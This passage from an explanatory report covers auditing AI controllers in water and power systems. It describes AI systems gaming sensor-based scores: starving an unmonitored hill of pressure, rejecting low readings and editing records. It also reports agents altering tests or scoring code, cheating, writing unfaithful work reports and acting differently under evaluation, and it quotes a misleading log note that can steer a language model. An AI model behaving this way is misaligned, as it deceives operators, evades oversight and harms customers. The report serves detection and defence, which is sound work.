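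For the other 414 visits, the investigators either had a good explanation or found too little evidence of staging. An auditor who had compared the telemetry with the sampling dates each month could have asked about a suspicious visit while the tanker drivers still remembered it.

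## When the AI system influences its own measurements

At Southern Water, staff made sampling results look better by keeping treated water away from the sampling point. An AI system that controls pumps and valves can also change what reaches a sensor, even if nobody intends it to. If a utility trains the system to raise a score based on a few sensors, the training favours any action that improves those readings, whether or not customers benefit.

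The table gives three routes by which an AI system can make a figure look better than the outcome:

| Route | Example | Are the raw readings authentic and accurate? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the sensor's surroundings | Sending more water to the streets that have pressure gauges | Yes | A measurement somewhere else |
| Choosing which data count | Rejecting low readings as faulty and filling the gaps with estimates | Yes, but the report leaves some out | Recomputing the figure from every raw reading |
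| Altering the record | Overwriting stored values | Only in copies from before the change | Comparing the record with signed readings or an outside copy |

An auditor can detect that an AI system has selected data or altered the record by comparing its report with the original readings, but this comparison does not reveal whether the system acted on the sensors' surroundings, because the readings and the report still match.

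### Three good gauges and a hill without water pressure

A hypothetical pumping station supplies two mains. The north main has three pressure gauges, A, B and C. The south main runs up a hill and has none. Engineers often give pressure in metres, the height that the pressure could push water up an open pipe. Every customer should get at least 15 metres. The AI system earns a point for each minute in which all three gauges show at least 20 metres, and loses points for using electricity.

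The pressure in a street is

*p* = *H* − *z* − *f* − *v*,

where *H* is the pressure at the station's outlet, *z* the street's height above the station, *f* the loss from friction in the pipes and *v* the loss at the valve. On a busy evening with the valves open, the outlet pressure is 34 metres. The top street on the hill is 8 metres above the station and loses 7 metres to friction and 1 at the valve, so it gets 18. Gauge C shows only 19, so the system earns no points.

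The system could start another pump, or it could partly close the valve on the south main, raising the pressure lost across the valve from 1 metre to 9. Taps on the hill would then run more slowly and the station would pump about 3.5 per cent less water. The friction loss would fall to 6 metres and the outlet pressure would rise to 36 metres. The top street would get 36 − 8 − 6 − 9 = 13 metres.

| Action | Gauge A | Gauge B | Gauge C | Top street on the hill | Electricity use |
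|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 22 m | 21 m | 19 m | 18 m | – |
| Start another pump | 25 m | 24 m | 22 m | 21 m | 9% higher |
| Partly close the south valve | 24 m | 23 m | 21 m | 13 m | 2% higher |

The electricity figures assume constant pump efficiency, so consumption depends on pressure times flow. Both actions earn the point, but closing the valve uses less electricity, so it scores better.

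The three gauges may have been a sensible choice originally. While operators kept the south valve open, good pressure at the gauges nearly always meant good pressure on the hill. That relationship depended on how people ran the network, and it ended when the AI system started using the valve.

An auditor who recomputes the score will get the same result. The signatures are valid, a portable gauge next to gauge C gives a matching reading, and the flows balance, because the water is moving as the record shows. A pressure logger on a hydrant in the top street would detect the low pressure. If its standard error is 0.5 metres, a reading of 13 metres is four standard errors below the 15-metre minimum. A fourth gauge on the north main might have shown another good reading, so the location of the gauges matters more than their number.

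The auditor can use a hydraulic model of the network to choose where to place an independent pressure sensor. For each valve and pump that the AI system controls, the model shows which unmonitored street loses the most pressure when the setting changes. Complaints about low water pressure, sorted by street, can also suggest a location and take less work to analyze.

The logger has to store readings every few minutes. If the top street gets 20 metres for 21 hours a day and 13 for the other three, its daily average is 19.1, which looks fine. The auditor should also compare the times of low pressure with the valve's recorded positions, because a burst pipe could cause the same drop. After two weeks, the finding might read:

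> Pressure at the three monitored points met the 20-metre target throughout the test. Readings from a logger in an unmonitored street contradict the claim that all customers received at least 15 metres. The logger recorded 13 metres on nine evenings, each time while the AI system had partly closed the valve on the south main.

### Rejected readings and altered records

Some plants use software to reject faulty readings and estimate replacements. If that software is part of the AI system, or uses the AI system's forecast, it may reject the readings that would lower the score. For example, a filter that discards unusual values will tend to discard a sudden drop in pressure.

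Suppose gauge C produces 525,600 readings in a year, one per minute, and 2,000 are below the 20-metre target. The software rejects 800 of these and replaces them with estimates above 20 metres, so the report shows 1,200 minutes below the target instead of 2,000. The auditor can find this by comparing rejection rates. The software rejected 40 per cent of the low readings, and if it rejected only 1 per cent of the others, the difference needs an explanation.

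There may be an innocent reason for rejecting low readings, since a gauge that loses power often reads zero. The auditor should set aside physically impossible values and check whether readings from nearby gauges also fell when the software rejected a low one. If they did, the rejected reading was probably real.

An AI system with permission to edit the historian could also change stored values directly. Signed readings and witnessed logs can expose this if the signing and logging began before the change. Comparing only file sizes is a poor test. In the web monitoring data that Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss, 294 of the 298 pages that changed between two observations stayed the same length.

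### The 2023 benchmark for measurement tampering

AI safety researchers call one version of this problem measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to make the result look good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) introduced the first collection of tests for it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system running a power plant buys and resells electricity instead of generating any, or hacks the electricity meters.

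Their experiments used text instead of physical equipment. They made four datasets:

| Dataset | What the detector has to establish | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a simulated vault after a short program has run | Three checks of the vault's contents |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI system in a story will really make its target profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transactions |
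| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three changes to it | Whether the changed text has three matching features |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | The results of its test cases |

Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. The hard cases are fake positives, where every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. In the vault dataset, for example, the diamond may be gone even though all three checks pass.

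In the most successful method, probing for evidence of tampering, the researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements from the text. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers, to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Finally, they apply the probe to examples whose measurements all look good.

The method relies on failed tampering attempts leaving traces. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers' summary on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of two cameras watching a vault. If an AI system hacks only one, the two videos conflict. A probe trained on such conflicts may also recognise an attempt that tampered with both cameras.

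Like Blakely and colleagues, the researchers scored detectors by AUC, which here measures how well a detector separates real positives from fake ones. The probe scored about 0.95 on the vault programs and 0.86 on the stories. On text properties, it beat the simplest methods but scored well below a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, none of the new methods beat the simplest ones.

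An auditor also needs a threshold for deciding which cases to investigate. In one vault experiment, the researchers estimated a threshold that should have let through 5 per cent of the fake positives, and it let through 3.8 per cent. That is encouraging, but the auditor would also need to know how many real positives it flagged.

Roger and colleagues point out that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the two datasets where their methods did worst. They also used fixed examples, so no AI system was adapting to avoid detection. They describe the probe as likely to be useful in practice but not robust.

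### Results since 2023

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) repeated the vault and story tests in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The same probe again performed best, and its scores rose to 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect the scores rose because of small differences in how they trained the model, and advise against comparing the two sets of results directly.

The paper's method, ACE, trains several classifiers that agree on the trusted examples but disagree confidently on some of the new ones. In the pressure example, one classifier might learn to detect whether the three gauges look good, and another whether customers have enough pressure. Both fit the data from before the AI system, when good gauge readings and sufficient pressure always occurred together. People can then use a few verified cases to choose between them.

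ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault programs and did somewhat worse on the stories. It doesn't use the untrusted measurements, so it might help when a system never leaves a failed attempt behind. But it needs an estimate of how often the two explanations disagree, and the classifiers may disagree over something irrelevant.

Other detectors look for unusual activity inside a model without assuming what caused it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a question contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They trained the detectors on easy questions where the models behaved correctly, then tested them on harder questions that included both kinds of behaviour.

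Some detectors did very well on arithmetic, but none worked across all the models and tasks. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, average scores on the other kinds of task were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Scores also fell on most tasks when the researchers used more names, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising the names instead of the faulty reasoning. A vendor's high detection score could likewise depend on an accidental pattern in its test data.

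None of this research tested sensors in a power or water system. The methods also need access to a model's internal numbers, which a vendor may refuse. Even with access, the methods might not help in the pressure example, because the three gauges agree, there is no failed tampering to learn from, and the AI system may never have received any data about the hill. A logger in the top street would be much cheaper and more reliable.

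The benchmark's more practical lesson is to measure an outcome in several ways that one action is unlikely to affect equally. At the imagined power plant, an auditor could compare electricity sales with fuel deliveries. If the plant were reselling electricity, it would have sold more than its fuel could produce.

### AI agents that raised the score

In software tests, AI agents have improved their scores without doing the task as intended. NIST, the US standards institute, collected several examples in late 2025. In January 2025, the testing organisation METR observed models changing the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. Scale AI, another evaluator, found models searching the internet for the answers. Blocking a website that hosted many of the answers lowered performance by about 15 per cent.

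NIST also describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic made versions of common tests that were impossible to pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no written rule. That standard fits the pressure example, since nothing prohibited the AI system from partly closing the valve. An auditor doesn't need to prove a motive to show that the score no longer measured what customers received.

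An agent's description of its work can also be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines programming agents whose reports didn't match what they had done. In one case, follow-up showed that a change had not reached where it was meant to go. Dealing with such a problem took a median of three user messages and 19 further tool calls by the agent. That may be acceptable for one programming task, but nobody could question a plant controller this way about every setpoint.

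None of these cases comes from live power or water control. Similar cases may have gone unnoticed there, because a system that games its monitored points produces good figures, which give the operator little reason to investigate.

### Misleading text in telemetry and logs

An auditor might use a language model to search years of logs. These contain text as well as numbers, such as operators' comments, device names, and the reasons an AI controller may record for its actions. The language model processes all of this together with its own instructions, so a sentence in a log can change what the model does.

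Suppose a comment next to a week of low pressures reads "gauge under review, disregard low values". It may be an honest note about a fault, an outdated note, or an attempt to mislead. A language model might accept it and leave the week out of its total, as a misleading note influenced two of the models in Xia's grid trials.

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents that run computer networks and cloud services. They include misleading instructions and falsified operating data among the threats. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, text that takes control of an agent also tends to deceive a monitor from the same model family.

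Numerical checks should therefore run in fixed code. A short program can count the minutes below 15 metres without reading the comments, so their wording cannot change the result. It should accept only numbers in the pressure column and stop if it finds anything else. If the auditor excludes a period because of a comment, they should write the exclusion as a rule, give evidence of the fault, and report the result with and without the exclusion.

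A language model can still help by finding comments that deserve attention, such as repeated complaints about one valve. The auditor should treat its answers as leads and check each one against the original records. To test whether the comments influence the model's answers, the auditor can run it on two copies of the log, one with the comments and one without. The auditor needs several runs on each copy because the answers vary even when the input is the same. If the model's pressure totals differ between the two copies, the auditor should not use it to calculate them.

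### Limiting what the AI system can influence

A controller needs permission to change setpoints, but not to edit the historian, mark readings as faulty, choose how to fill gaps or change the program that calculates its score. The utility should give those other permissions to separate accounts that the AI system can't use. The auditor should watch someone attempt a harmless test write from the AI system's account and confirm that it fails.

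Bilal and colleagues describe each level of an agent's authority by which tools the agent may use to read data, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it can't bypass. They also separate permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out. Their survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change settings, so a utility has good reason to grant write access more slowly than read access.

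Permissions alone would not have prevented the low pressure on the hill, because operating the valve was part of the AI system's job. A separate check could have rejected any valve position for which the hydraulic model predicted less than 15 metres of pressure in any street. Adding the hill to the score would also help, but a system could still allow low pressure in streets the score left out.

The auditor needs some measurement points that give the controller no data. It can use temporary loggers that send their readings directly to the auditor, and move them to different streets every few weeks. The readings must stay out of the controller's inputs, training data and score, or those streets become monitored points like the others. If the readings show a problem, the utility will need them to fix it. The utility can then install a permanent gauge there while the auditor moves the logger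 elsewhere.

A language-model agent may also have access to work orders or calendars that mention the audit. Anthropic cautions on its Alignment Science Blog that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. The auditor should keep the visit schedule off systems that the agent can read.

Auditors should change their checks over time. *Data-NoMAD* (2025), a paper on fabricated survey data, points out that publishing the evidence of a fraud also shows others how to avoid detection. A vendor could similarly adjust its system after every audit until it passes a fixed list of tests.

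Instrument checks can vary in the same way. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, test radiation detectors for use in nuclear inspections. They vary a detector's settings at random and compare its measurements with those of a trusted copy, allowing for normal manufacturing differences between genuine detectors. To detect the tampering, they had to look at how the difference in measurements changed with the settings, as well as the order of the tests. An auditor could apply a random series of pressures to a plant's pressure gauge and a reference gauge, instead of checking the same two values every year.

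The auditor and the utility can agree on the rules beforehand even if some checks are kept secret. The specification can fix the minimum pressure, the logger's tolerance and the number of visits, while leaving out the streets and dates.
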